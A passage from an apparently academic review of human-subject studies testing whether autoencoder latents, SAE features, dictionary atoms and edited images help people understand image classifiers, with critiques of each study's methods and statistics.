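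A prediction test like this can be wrong in either direction about whether people understand a feature. People can match pictures without knowing what the feature is, or know exactly what it is but be unable to read its value from a still image. Poor predictions about rotation, for example, wouldn't mean that people don't understand rotation.

### Handwritten digits

The slider task does not need known factors, so Ross and colleagues could also use it on MNIST. They recruited until they had 105 people, 15 for each of seven models, and gave each person seven targets. A match here required 75% agreement.

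| Model | Targets matched, 5 features | Targets matched, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 35% |
| VAE | 40% | Not tested |
| InfoGAN | 51% | Not tested |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | Not tested |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 71% |

InfoGAN is an image generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty that pushes its latent features toward statistical independence. The ordinary VAE hardly improved on the plain autoencoder. The best model had also learned from digit labels, and its users could pick the digit directly and then adjust the style with sliders. The middle-level features hypothesis does not rely on labels, so the β-TCVAE, which used none, is better evidence for it.

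The study excluded participants who matched no targets. That left 88% of participants for the ten-feature model with labels but only 42% for the ten-feature plain autoencoder. Excluding these participants raises the average more when there are more of them, so the real gap between the two models is probably wider than the table shows.

Ten students did the task while thinking aloud, and they could type a name next to each slider. For the five-feature model with labels, they independently wrote similar names, such as "rotate" and "rotation", or "thick" and "line thickness". For the β-TCVAE, they often wrote strings of digits such as "3-5-6", meaning that the slider turned one digit into another. One participant felt able to understand some sliders physically but said "there's not an agreed upon word" for what the sliders did, so a test that asked only for names would have missed this understanding.

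People who did not understand the sliders often moved them one at a time and watched whether the agreement percentage rose or fell. This trial and error must account for some of the plain autoencoder's 38%, but it's unlikely to explain the differences between models, because people with understandable sliders went to the right one and improved over successive targets.

The slider task is hard to extend to SAEs because they have thousands of features and their decoders usually produce activations rather than pictures. Ross and colleagues also didn't test faces, so we can't tell how well people would do with the ten-feature face VAE that the Naples group used.

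### Neurons against directions, scored automatically

Most evidence on whether people understand features inside a classifier comes from a two-choice task. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a neuron, nine that activate it least, and two new images. They pick the new image that also activates the neuron strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel) used this task to compare nine vision models, with 80 units from each.

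Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wanted to compare neurons with other directions in activation space without paying for new participants. They took the five images that most activate a neuron or direction and averaged how alike each pair looks, according to a network-based measure. To check this measure, they gave it the same choices that people had faced in the earlier experiment. It matched people moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50 (an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and less well in later ones, so they ran their main comparison on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

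Directions from k-means clustering averaged −0.0159 and those from the best SAE averaged −0.0188, where values closer to zero mean more similar images. The SAE scored better than the individual neurons, and k-means also scored better than principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation.

The index probably favours k-means, so this result may be less bad for SAEs than it looks. The images that most activate a cluster are the ones closest to its centre, so they are similar in everything the layer encodes. Images that strongly activate an SAE feature only have to share that feature. A "striped" feature that responds to zebras, shirts and deckchairs would score poorly, although people would understand it at once.

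Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters scored higher than neurons in an untrained network, so at least part of the advantage comes from grouping similar images rather than from recovering something the network has learned. No person judged the k-means or SAE directions in this study.

### Neurons against dictionary atoms, judged by people

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that compared neurons with dictionary atoms, using the two-choice task. Of the 481 participants, 392 passed the checks. Each person did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary atoms.

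The experiment used a dictionary from CRAFT, which relies on non-negative matrix factorisation, so it did not test SAEs. For each of 80 neurons per network, the program took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten atoms from the whole layer's activations on those images. It then kept the atom that was strongest in the most images.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with atoms |
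|---|---|---|---|
| I: original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Experiment II tries to prevent a shortcut. If all the least activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject the query image with a monkey in it without working out what the neuron responds to. The program therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories that contained both. With this control, the advantage of atoms on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. The team's inspection of the trials suggested that the control only partly removed the shortcut.

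People also did better with atoms from deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend. This fits the idea that neurons become more mixed with depth, at least in networks like these. Still, people were right more than three times out of four with single neurons, so neurons were often understandable too.

The researchers measured how much each atom and neuron mattered to the classifier by multiplying its value by its gradient. Atoms were about as important as the matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16. So people's better performance with atoms did not come from choosing atoms that the classifier ignores.

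I would be more cautious about how the atoms were picked.

The experiment compared a neuron with the most dominant of ten dictionary atoms, and participants did not see the other nine. Colin and colleagues fitted each dictionary to images selected for one neuron, and they leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

### The flaw in two-choice tests

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do the task by elimination alone, using trials from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. They kept the least activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, people should have scored 50%.

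Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people). Both results are reliably above 50%. Because they differ, the same raw score can reflect different amounts of understanding.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. However, ResNet-50's higher baseline left less room for improvement. Its score was 57.5% of the way from its baseline to a perfect score, compared with 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The safest conclusion is that the task cannot rank these two models.

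The comparison of neurons with atoms has the same weakness, because nobody measured a baseline for the atoms. The atoms' least activating images may be easier to rule out, but that is unlikely to fully explain their lead, which grew when Experiment II made elimination harder.

### Asking people to rate features

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features that are part of the classifier itself. Each layer of the classifier acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input, and the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of the features' contributions.

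Thirty-eight volunteers rated features from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. The sample contained 100 SAE features from an early layer and 100 from a late one, plus 30 ordinary channels from each layer for comparison. Each question showed the ten images that activated a feature most, usually with maps of the pixels responsible. Volunteers rated the SAE features well above the channels in both layers.

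Half of the questions about SAE features left out the maps, and no volunteer saw the same feature both with and without them. The maps seemed to help most in the early layer, by about half a point on average. One feature for upward curves gained 2.5 points, which makes sense because ten photographs that share only a curve look unrelated until the curve is highlighted.

However, the chart of this effect covers only features that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Each version had about four raters, so some of those low averages were probably due to chance, and a second group would have rated those features higher even without maps. The half-point gain may therefore overstate the benefit of the maps.

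A rating also records whether people feel they understand a feature. The volunteers did not have to say what the feature was or predict anything, so if they confidently misunderstood it, that would count as a success.

### Pointing and describing

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues replaces the two-choice task with tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. It covers six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained without a fixed list of classes.

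The team trained an SAE on each model's final activations and a linear classifier on top of the model. For each of 559 photographs from different categories, they selected the three features that mattered most to the classifier's prediction. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Unlike a random sample, these features would all appear in an explanation.

Participants saw one synthetic and nine real images that strongly activate the feature, with heat maps of where the feature is active in them. One group then clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to be active. The other group described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The clicking task resembles the small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, but it covers nearly 6,000 features. The analysis includes 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

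A click's score depends on the heat map of the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & p\ge p_\mu\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 91% of the pixels, the score is 0.85. Clicking on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the study calls the chance level, but random clicks would average $0.75-p_\mu/2$, or 0.4 in this example. Maps with one small hot spot tend to have a high $p_\mu$, so the formula, if anything, lowers the scores of features with a narrow focus.

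The study scores the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and crops from the images that most activate the feature. Unrelated descriptions have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the results, with click scores multiplied by 100.

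| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People can evidently locate many of these features, but the four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Models that performed better on standard vision benchmarks did not have more understandable features.

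ViT-B's lead depends somewhat on the method used to make the heat maps. When the team rescored the same clicks with maps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results were more stable. With six other models in place of CLIP as the judge, ViT-B stayed ahead of the foundation models of its size and SigLIP stayed last.

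Supervised training may help because a model that learns to sort photographs into named classes may develop features for whole classes, rather than middle-level features, and whole classes are easy to point to and name. The plausibility score does little to distinguish between these two kinds of feature. In one example, the feature seemed to represent a stingray's bulging eyes. That description scored 0.29, but "stingray" alone scored 0.261, about as high as the typical description for DINOv3.

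### Confidence without understanding

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility. Convincing example images can evidently give people the wrong idea. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings, including the FaCT study, although it doesn't show that the FaCT volunteers were wrong.

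A good score on a technical measure of SAE quality doesn't guarantee that people will understand the features. When the team trained a second SAE on each model, 84% of DINOv2's features had a close match in the new dictionary, the highest share among the six models. The share for DINOv3 was only 51%, yet people located its features better than DINOv2's. SigLIP's SAE had the most accurate reconstruction but some of the least understandable features.

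### What goes with understandable features

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. The strongest candidate was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Locality correlated at 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It plausibly helps because people can easily see what nine heat maps have in common if each highlights a wheel, but have to guess if the maps cover most of the scene. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on clicks.

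The other candidate was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one collection of human judgements, its correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85. On a second, they were 0.6 to 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which butterflies look most alike, showed no clear relationship with understandability.

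The study reports more than 30 correlations, all based on the same six models, so a few would probably look impressive by luck. It calls them rank correlations, but six models without ties cannot produce a rank correlation of 0.91 (the nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94). They are probably ordinary correlations, which one or two unusual models can strongly influence. Locality and broad similarity may also occur together in these models, in which case the data cannot separate their effects. Training the same model with and without an incentive for local features would be a much better test.

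### From one feature to a decision

These experiments support a modest version of the hypothesis. People can work with the latent features of some autoencoders, and they recognise dictionary atoms somewhat more reliably than neurons. But none of them compared latent features with pixels. A single pixel has no recurring meaning to recognise, so comparing latent features with a whole saliency map would be more useful, and that requires a task about the classifier's decision.

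Understanding features one at a time doesn't guarantee understanding an explanation made of several. If a user understands 80% of a classifier's features, and understanding one feature doesn't change the chance of understanding another, the user would understand every feature in about half of three-feature explanations and only 11% of ten-feature explanations.

The experiments also teach people a feature from its strongest examples, which can mislead them about what else activates it. For example, the strongest images for one VGG16 dimension suggested "animal", but the dimension missed many animals. Similarly, a user who learned "wheel" from nine close-ups of cars could misinterpret the feature when it contributes to a decision about a round window.

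Some influential features may have no recognisable meaning. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few features in FaCT's early layers that were active for every image, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. They suspect these features represent the average activation. A random sample of 100 features from thousands would probably miss them, and the 2026 study excluded any feature active on more than 10% of image patches. This exclusion is reasonable for comparing recognisable features, but it means the scores may leave out part of what influences the classifier's output.

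A user who recognises every feature still needs to know how each one affected the classification. In one FaCT example, the classifier labels a basketball photograph "volleyball". Features for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs all contribute to both classes. Recognising them explains why the classifier could confuse the two sports, but not why it scored volleyball higher.

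## Experiments on whether explanations help people understand a classifier

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new picture, or at least name the properties it relies on. A user who can recognize every ball and jersey in the pictures may still be unable to do either. To measure this kind of understanding, researchers have to compare an explanation with a simpler baseline, usually just the same pictures and the classifier's answers, because people can learn a good deal from those alone.

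### Predicting the classifier's answer

Heat maps set the standard that latent features would have to beat. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowd workers, of whom 723 passed the checks for three tasks. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heat map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without any maps, since a map might give the answer away. Everyone did this three times. The score for a type of explanation is

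$$\text{Utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

If people predict 75% of the answers with explanations and 60% without, the utility is 1.25.

In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM, the best of six heat-map methods, raised participants' average accuracy from 62% to 82%, a utility of 1.34. The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-botanists can hardly tell apart, and the best methods reached a utility of 1.13. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, with half of the classifier's answers wrong so that knowing about foxes would not help. None of the six methods raised accuracy above that of the group without maps, which was right about 60% of the time.

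Another group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the classifier. The utility of these maps was between 0.94 and 1.02, so the gains in the first two tasks did not come from just seeing a map.

Colin and colleagues also ran deletion tests on the maps. Some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful to people, so a high faithfulness score cannot replace a user study. They suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. But that pattern depends heavily on comparing three tasks that differ in many other ways.

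### Learned concepts on the same test

If heat maps fall short because they don't show what the classifier has detected, learned concepts should do better. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a ResNet50 labels an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two concepts that CRAFT found most influential for this answer look like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. A heat map could only have marked the ground and the legs. The paper reports that CRAFT helped people significantly in two of three tasks, tested with the procedure of Colin and colleagues.

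In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison with 465 people and a new second task, and got a different result for CRAFT. Their method explains a classifier's answer with its neurons instead of dictionary atoms. It adds up the neurons' contributions, largest first, until the predicted class is ahead of all the others. Then it blurs parts of the photograph until a chosen neuron falls below its usual level for that class, and shows people the part whose blurring caused the drop. For a ResNet-50, one neuron was typically enough to reproduce the answer.

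| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

The conflict over CRAFT is hard to resolve. Geng and colleagues adapted the image sets, and their versions seem to have been easier. People without explanations predicted 86% of the fox answers, compared with 60% in the original experiment, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.17. Geng and colleagues also point out that the earlier analyses assumed the scores were normally distributed, which they are not. Each group found that its own method worked, so a test by a third group would be more convincing than either result.

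Besides using neurons rather than learned features, VisionLogic differs from the other method in how many units it shows and how it marks the relevant part of the picture. Any of these differences could explain its lead, so the lead isn't evidence that neurons are better than learned features either.

No method helped people with the foxes. According to Geng and colleagues, CRAFT had not helped with them in its original study either. This casts some doubt on the idea that people only lacked the "what", because CRAFT and VisionLogic both try to supply it. Perhaps a patch that shows a fox's ear is still too vague, or perhaps the classifier's mistakes follow no rule simple enough to learn from fifteen examples.

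### Changing one property of a picture

An edited picture can be more specific than a patch, because the user sees the ear change shape and the classifier's score change with it. StylEx, which Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining in Style*, produces such edits. Its encoder turns a picture $x$ into a code, and the program appends the classifier's output $C(x)$. A linear step converts the result into style coordinates, which control an image generator called StyleGAN2. The generator draws a new version of the picture, $x'$, so the whole system is an autoencoder with the style coordinates as its latent features. Training minimises

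$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}+\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\bigr)$$

The first term is small when a second network fails to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones. The second is a standard smoothness penalty for this generator, and the third measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. The last penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for $x'$ and $x$, which makes the generator less likely to leave out details that the classifier uses.

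A search for the coordinates that matter then raises and lowers each coordinate in many pictures and averages the effect on the logit of a target class. The search adds the coordinate with the largest effect to a list and sets aside the pictures for which that change had a large effect by itself. It repeats the process on the remaining pictures, so later coordinates tend to cover cases that the earlier ones missed.

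In the first user test, people watched two animations of the same coordinate changing in different pictures. They then chose which of two more animations showed that coordinate, so guessing would be right half the time. In a separate test without people, the researchers changed up to ten of the top coordinates and counted how often the classifier's answer switched. They repeated that test with a generator trained without the classifier.

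| Classifier | People recognised the change | Answer switched | Answer switched, generator trained without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | Not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Retinal disease | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

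The last column is relevant to the Naples group's argument for learning features independently of the classifier. Leaving the classifier out of training made almost no difference for faces. For retinas, it made the method fail, because every generated picture showed a healthy retina, with no sign of disease left to edit. The Naples group tested its VAE on faces, which may be the kind of image where independent features are safest.

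Other participants used one to four words to describe what they saw changing. For the top coordinate of the age classifier, they all used the word "glasses". All but one of the coordinates had a word that everyone used in their description. Fewer than half of the coordinates chosen by an earlier method had such a word.

Participants recognised and named features very well, but they answered no questions about the classifier. Someone who writes "glasses" may not know whether glasses push the classifier's answer towards older or younger, or by how much. The results for cats and dogs show that a change can be easy to recognise but have little influence on the classifier. People recognised 93% of the changes, but ten changes together switched only a quarter of the answers. Switching 94% took forty coordinates, more than anyone could keep in mind.

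A replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the method from scratch and tested it on 54 people. It concludes that people can identify the attributes "to a certain degree", though its pictures had lower resolution and quality than the originals.

### Edited medical images and a panel of experts

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) used StylEx on eight medical classifiers of retina photographs, outer-eye photographs or chest X-rays. A panel that included an ophthalmologist, a radiologist, engineers and social scientists looked at each edit and discussed what it showed and why it might affect the classifier.

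Some edits showed familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged left side of the heart. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye. When StylEx made the eyeliner thicker, the predicted probability of low haemoglobin rose, as did the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel suggested that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex, since anaemia is common among women of reproductive age. A heat map would probably have highlighted the eyelid, and a doctor could easily have mistaken that for a medical sign.

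Other cases were harder to interpret. A paler eyelid margin raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel thought this might reflect a disease of the eyelid glands that is more common in people with diabetes, but this link has not been tested. For the chest X-rays, one edit changed the exposure, but in one place the paper describes the suspicious images as overexposed, and in others as underexposed. The experts could see some other edits but could not clearly describe or explain them.

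The eyeliner case is the best example of people learning something important about a classifier from a latent feature, but it is a single case from a study without a comparison group. Nobody checked whether the panel could predict the classifier's answers afterwards, or whether the same experts would have noticed the eyeliner by looking through photographs sorted by the classifier's score.

### When the researchers know the right answer

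Sorted pictures were a strong alternative to explanations in an experiment where the researchers knew what the classifier relied on. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs sits inwards or outwards. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were also related to the type of animal, while background and posture were not. A program draws the animals, so the researchers could change one attribute at a time and record the effect. Changing the legs switched 41.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape.

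Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. Of the 240 people who finished, 192 remained after the researchers removed those who had clearly misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Each person saw one of three aids. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ranging from those the classifier labelled Peeky with very high confidence to those it labelled Stretchy with very high confidence. The second showed edited pictures, and the third showed concepts found by matrix factorisation, with the matching regions highlighted.

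| Attribute | Relevant? | Correct with sorted pictures | Correct with edited pictures | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concepts misled people more than they helped. About 81% of people who saw them thought that the background mattered, and only 46% thought that the legs did. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture, but the highlights often covered the whole animal, mixing its colour, shape and posture together. The concepts could have been stronger, though. They came from a layer about halfway through the network, and the best five had correlations of 0.21 to 0.34 with the classifier's score.

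The edited pictures were not clearly better overall than the sorted ones, since the difference of 3.7 points could easily be chance. But they did help people find the legs and the colour. Colour was hard to find in the sorted pictures because many participants looked for a rule without exceptions. One wrote that if colour mattered, all the animals of one type would be the same colour. An edit that turns a single animal from red to blue makes a weak tendency easier to see.

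But edits can also make an irrelevant property look relevant. The background changed slightly in the edited pictures, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.662. Of the 21 people who noticed this change, 12 decided that the background was relevant. They had some reason to, since changing the background switched 2.6% of the classifier's answers, not far below the figure for block shape. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

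In pilot studies, participants were willing to approve a classifier for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they trust a classifier is therefore a poor test of whether they understand it.

### Why an invertible network is not an autoencoder

The edited pictures of Sixt and colleagues came from an invertible network $\varphi$. It turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$ from which an exact inverse can recover the picture, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

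$$z=\varphi(x),\qquad f(x)=w\cdot z+b,\qquad \tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$$

Moving $z$ along $w$ changes the score by exactly $\alpha\,w\cdot w$. If $w=(2,1)$, for example, setting $\alpha=-1$ lowers the score by 5.

Unlike an autoencoder, an invertible network leaves no residual, and because the network is itself the classifier, its edits cannot miss what the classifier uses. This makes it a best case for edited pictures, though it cannot be attached to an existing classifier. An autoencoder that blurs the legs or the colour would probably help people less.

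An autoencoder might do better at showing properties separately. An edit along $w$ changes the legs, colour and block shape together, and people have to separate them by eye, whereas StylEx shows one coordinate at a time. If each coordinate controlled only one property, a user could see its effect directly. That advantage disappears if a coordinate mixes legs with background, and people evidently notice even small unwanted changes.

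### Latent shift and confidence in wrong answers

Latent shift makes the same kind of combined edit with an ordinary autoencoder. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, trained an autoencoder on chest X-rays without using the classifier $f$. To explain a prediction, the program encodes the X-ray as $z$, moves the code along the gradient of the classifier's score, and decodes the result:

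$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ should make the sign of disease more pronounced, and a negative $\lambda$ should make it fade. The program decodes pictures for a range of $\lambda$ values and plays them as a short animation. If the program moved the pixels directly along the gradient, it could change the score with alterations too small to see. The decoder prevents this by drawing only pictures that resemble X-rays. For an invertible network with a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the formula gives the edit that Sixt and colleagues used.

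The size of the code affects how readable the animation is. With a large code, the edits were scattered spots near the heart, while a smaller one made the heart visibly grow and shrink. If the code was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared. Larger codes gave better agreement with the regions that experts had marked, even though the animations looked worse to the researchers. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers.

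Two radiologists used the method to judge 240 predictions covering six conditions. Half of the predictions were false positives, meaning that the classifier predicted a condition that wasn't in the X-ray's label. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with three ordinary heat maps and once with the animation and a heat map made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

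Compared with the heat maps, the animation raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant change. Confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points, which could be chance.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, gives results by condition. The method looked most promising for masses, where radiologists' confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. Since all six conditions had the same number of cases, these figures imply that confidence in the other four rose by about 0.1 on average for both correct and wrong predictions. For those four, the animation increased radiologists' confidence without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

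The report suggests one reason for the result on masses. The classifier sometimes classified a port, a small device implanted under the skin, as a mass. When the animation shrank the port, a radiologist could see at once that the prediction was wrong. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier predicted pneumothorax, or air around the lung, from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it.

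Both radiologists preferred the animations, but there were only two of them, and the more experienced one, identified as E.Z., appears to be Evan Zucker, a co-author of the paper. They also inevitably knew which method they were looking at. Radiologists can read an X-ray without the classifier, so their confidence depends on their own diagnosis as well as what they have learned about the classifier.

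The residual is a problem here too. Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through the autoencoder without any shift and found that the predicted probabilities fell by 0.12 on average when the condition was present. For images with a mass, the probability predicted by the classifier used in the reader study fell from 0.61 to 0.49, just below its threshold of 0.5. The autoencoder had removed some of the evidence before the animation began, so the radiologists could not see that evidence change.

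### Recent user studies

Letting people make the edits themselves may help, but it also gives them more to handle. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. In one version, people could use drop-down menus to change six parts of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the explanation and prediction changed. Half of the participants found this overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next, which is a sensible but slow way to separate causes. Six people used the edits to clear up a misunderstanding about the concept-based explanations. Ratings of how well people understood the classifier did not differ significantly between this version and the others. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the researchers could not check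 whether anyone's understanding was correct.

Studies of SAEs have mostly tested whether people understand the features, not whether the features help people understand a classifier. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged how interpretable SAE features and neurons were, but they did not try to predict a classifier's output. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing whether features help. Its participants spent 30 minutes looking for SAE features associated with a classifier's predictions and mistakes. However, the classifier sorted news articles, not images, and the evaluation was open-ended, with no known answers.

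Researchers have also run user studies on explanations made with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers rated how well text reports reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias that the researchers had planted in a classifier. The reports did not use autoencoder features. *Mediffusion* (2024) collected 280 expert assessments of edited medical images, but the experts rated how visible the disease was, not what the classifier had relied on.

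No published experiment appears to have tested whether latent features help people understand an image classifier better than pixels do. The latent shift study comes closest, because it compared an autoencoder's edits with heat maps, but it combined all the latent features into one animation and measured confidence rather than understanding. A good test could use the kit foxes and red foxes. One group would study heat maps, another a few StylEx coordinates, and a third only the classifier's outputs. All three groups would then predict the classifier's outputs for new fox images.

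## Choosing the features for a given user and question

Few researchers who build explanations from learned features state their criteria for choosing those features. Apicella and colleagues in the Naples group list four in their 2020 dictionary paper. A dictionary should rebuild images with little error and use few atoms per image. Each atom should cover only a small part of the image and differ as much as possible from the others.

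They applied these criteria to the digit and clothing images in stages. It took at least 100 principal components to explain more than 95% of the variance in the images, so they gave each dictionary 200 atoms. They then trained dictionaries with sparsity settings between 0.6 and 0.8 and kept those with a good balance between error and sparsity. The settings refer to a scale devised by Patrik Hoyer. For a list $v$ of $n$ numbers,

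$$\text{sparsity}(v)=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_i|v_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}{\sqrt n-1}$$

This is 0 if all the numbers are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. An atom whose lit pixels are all equally bright covers about 139 of the image's 784 pixels at a setting of 0.6, and about 41 at 0.8.

Many of the atoms still resembled each other, so an explanation could divide the credit for one stroke among several near-copies. Ruling out similar atoms during training would have taken too much computation. Apicella and colleagues instead used k-medoids to group the finished atoms into 25 clusters, then kept the most central atom in each and discarded the other 175. In explanations of ten random images, the mean distance between atoms rose from 2.3 to 2.8.

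Improving one property of the features makes another worse. If it takes at least 100 principal components to explain 95% of the variance, no set of 25 atoms can explain that much, because principal components explain the most variance for a given number of directions. Small atoms also make it harder to keep codes short. A digit with 160 lit pixels needs at least four atoms of 40 pixels, but one large atom might be enough. Atoms that are too sparse can become scattered points that nobody recognises, because Hoyer's scale doesn't measure whether the lit pixels touch.

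Distance is also an imperfect measure of difference. Two copies of the same short line that don't overlap are as far apart as a line and an equally bright curve elsewhere in the image.

None of the four criteria involves the classifier or the person asking. Someone who wants to know why an image was classified as a 4 rather than a 9 needs an atom that shows whether the loop is closed, and a dictionary could do well on all four criteria without containing such an atom.

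### How fine the features should be

When the features are image segments, a user can move from a coarse explanation to a finer one that is consistent with it, because the finer scores add up to the coarser ones. In their paper on birds and cars, Apicella and colleagues explain the label "black swan" by the body and beak at the coarse level, and by the neck and head one level down. LIME can also run on both sets of segments, but its two results need not be consistent.

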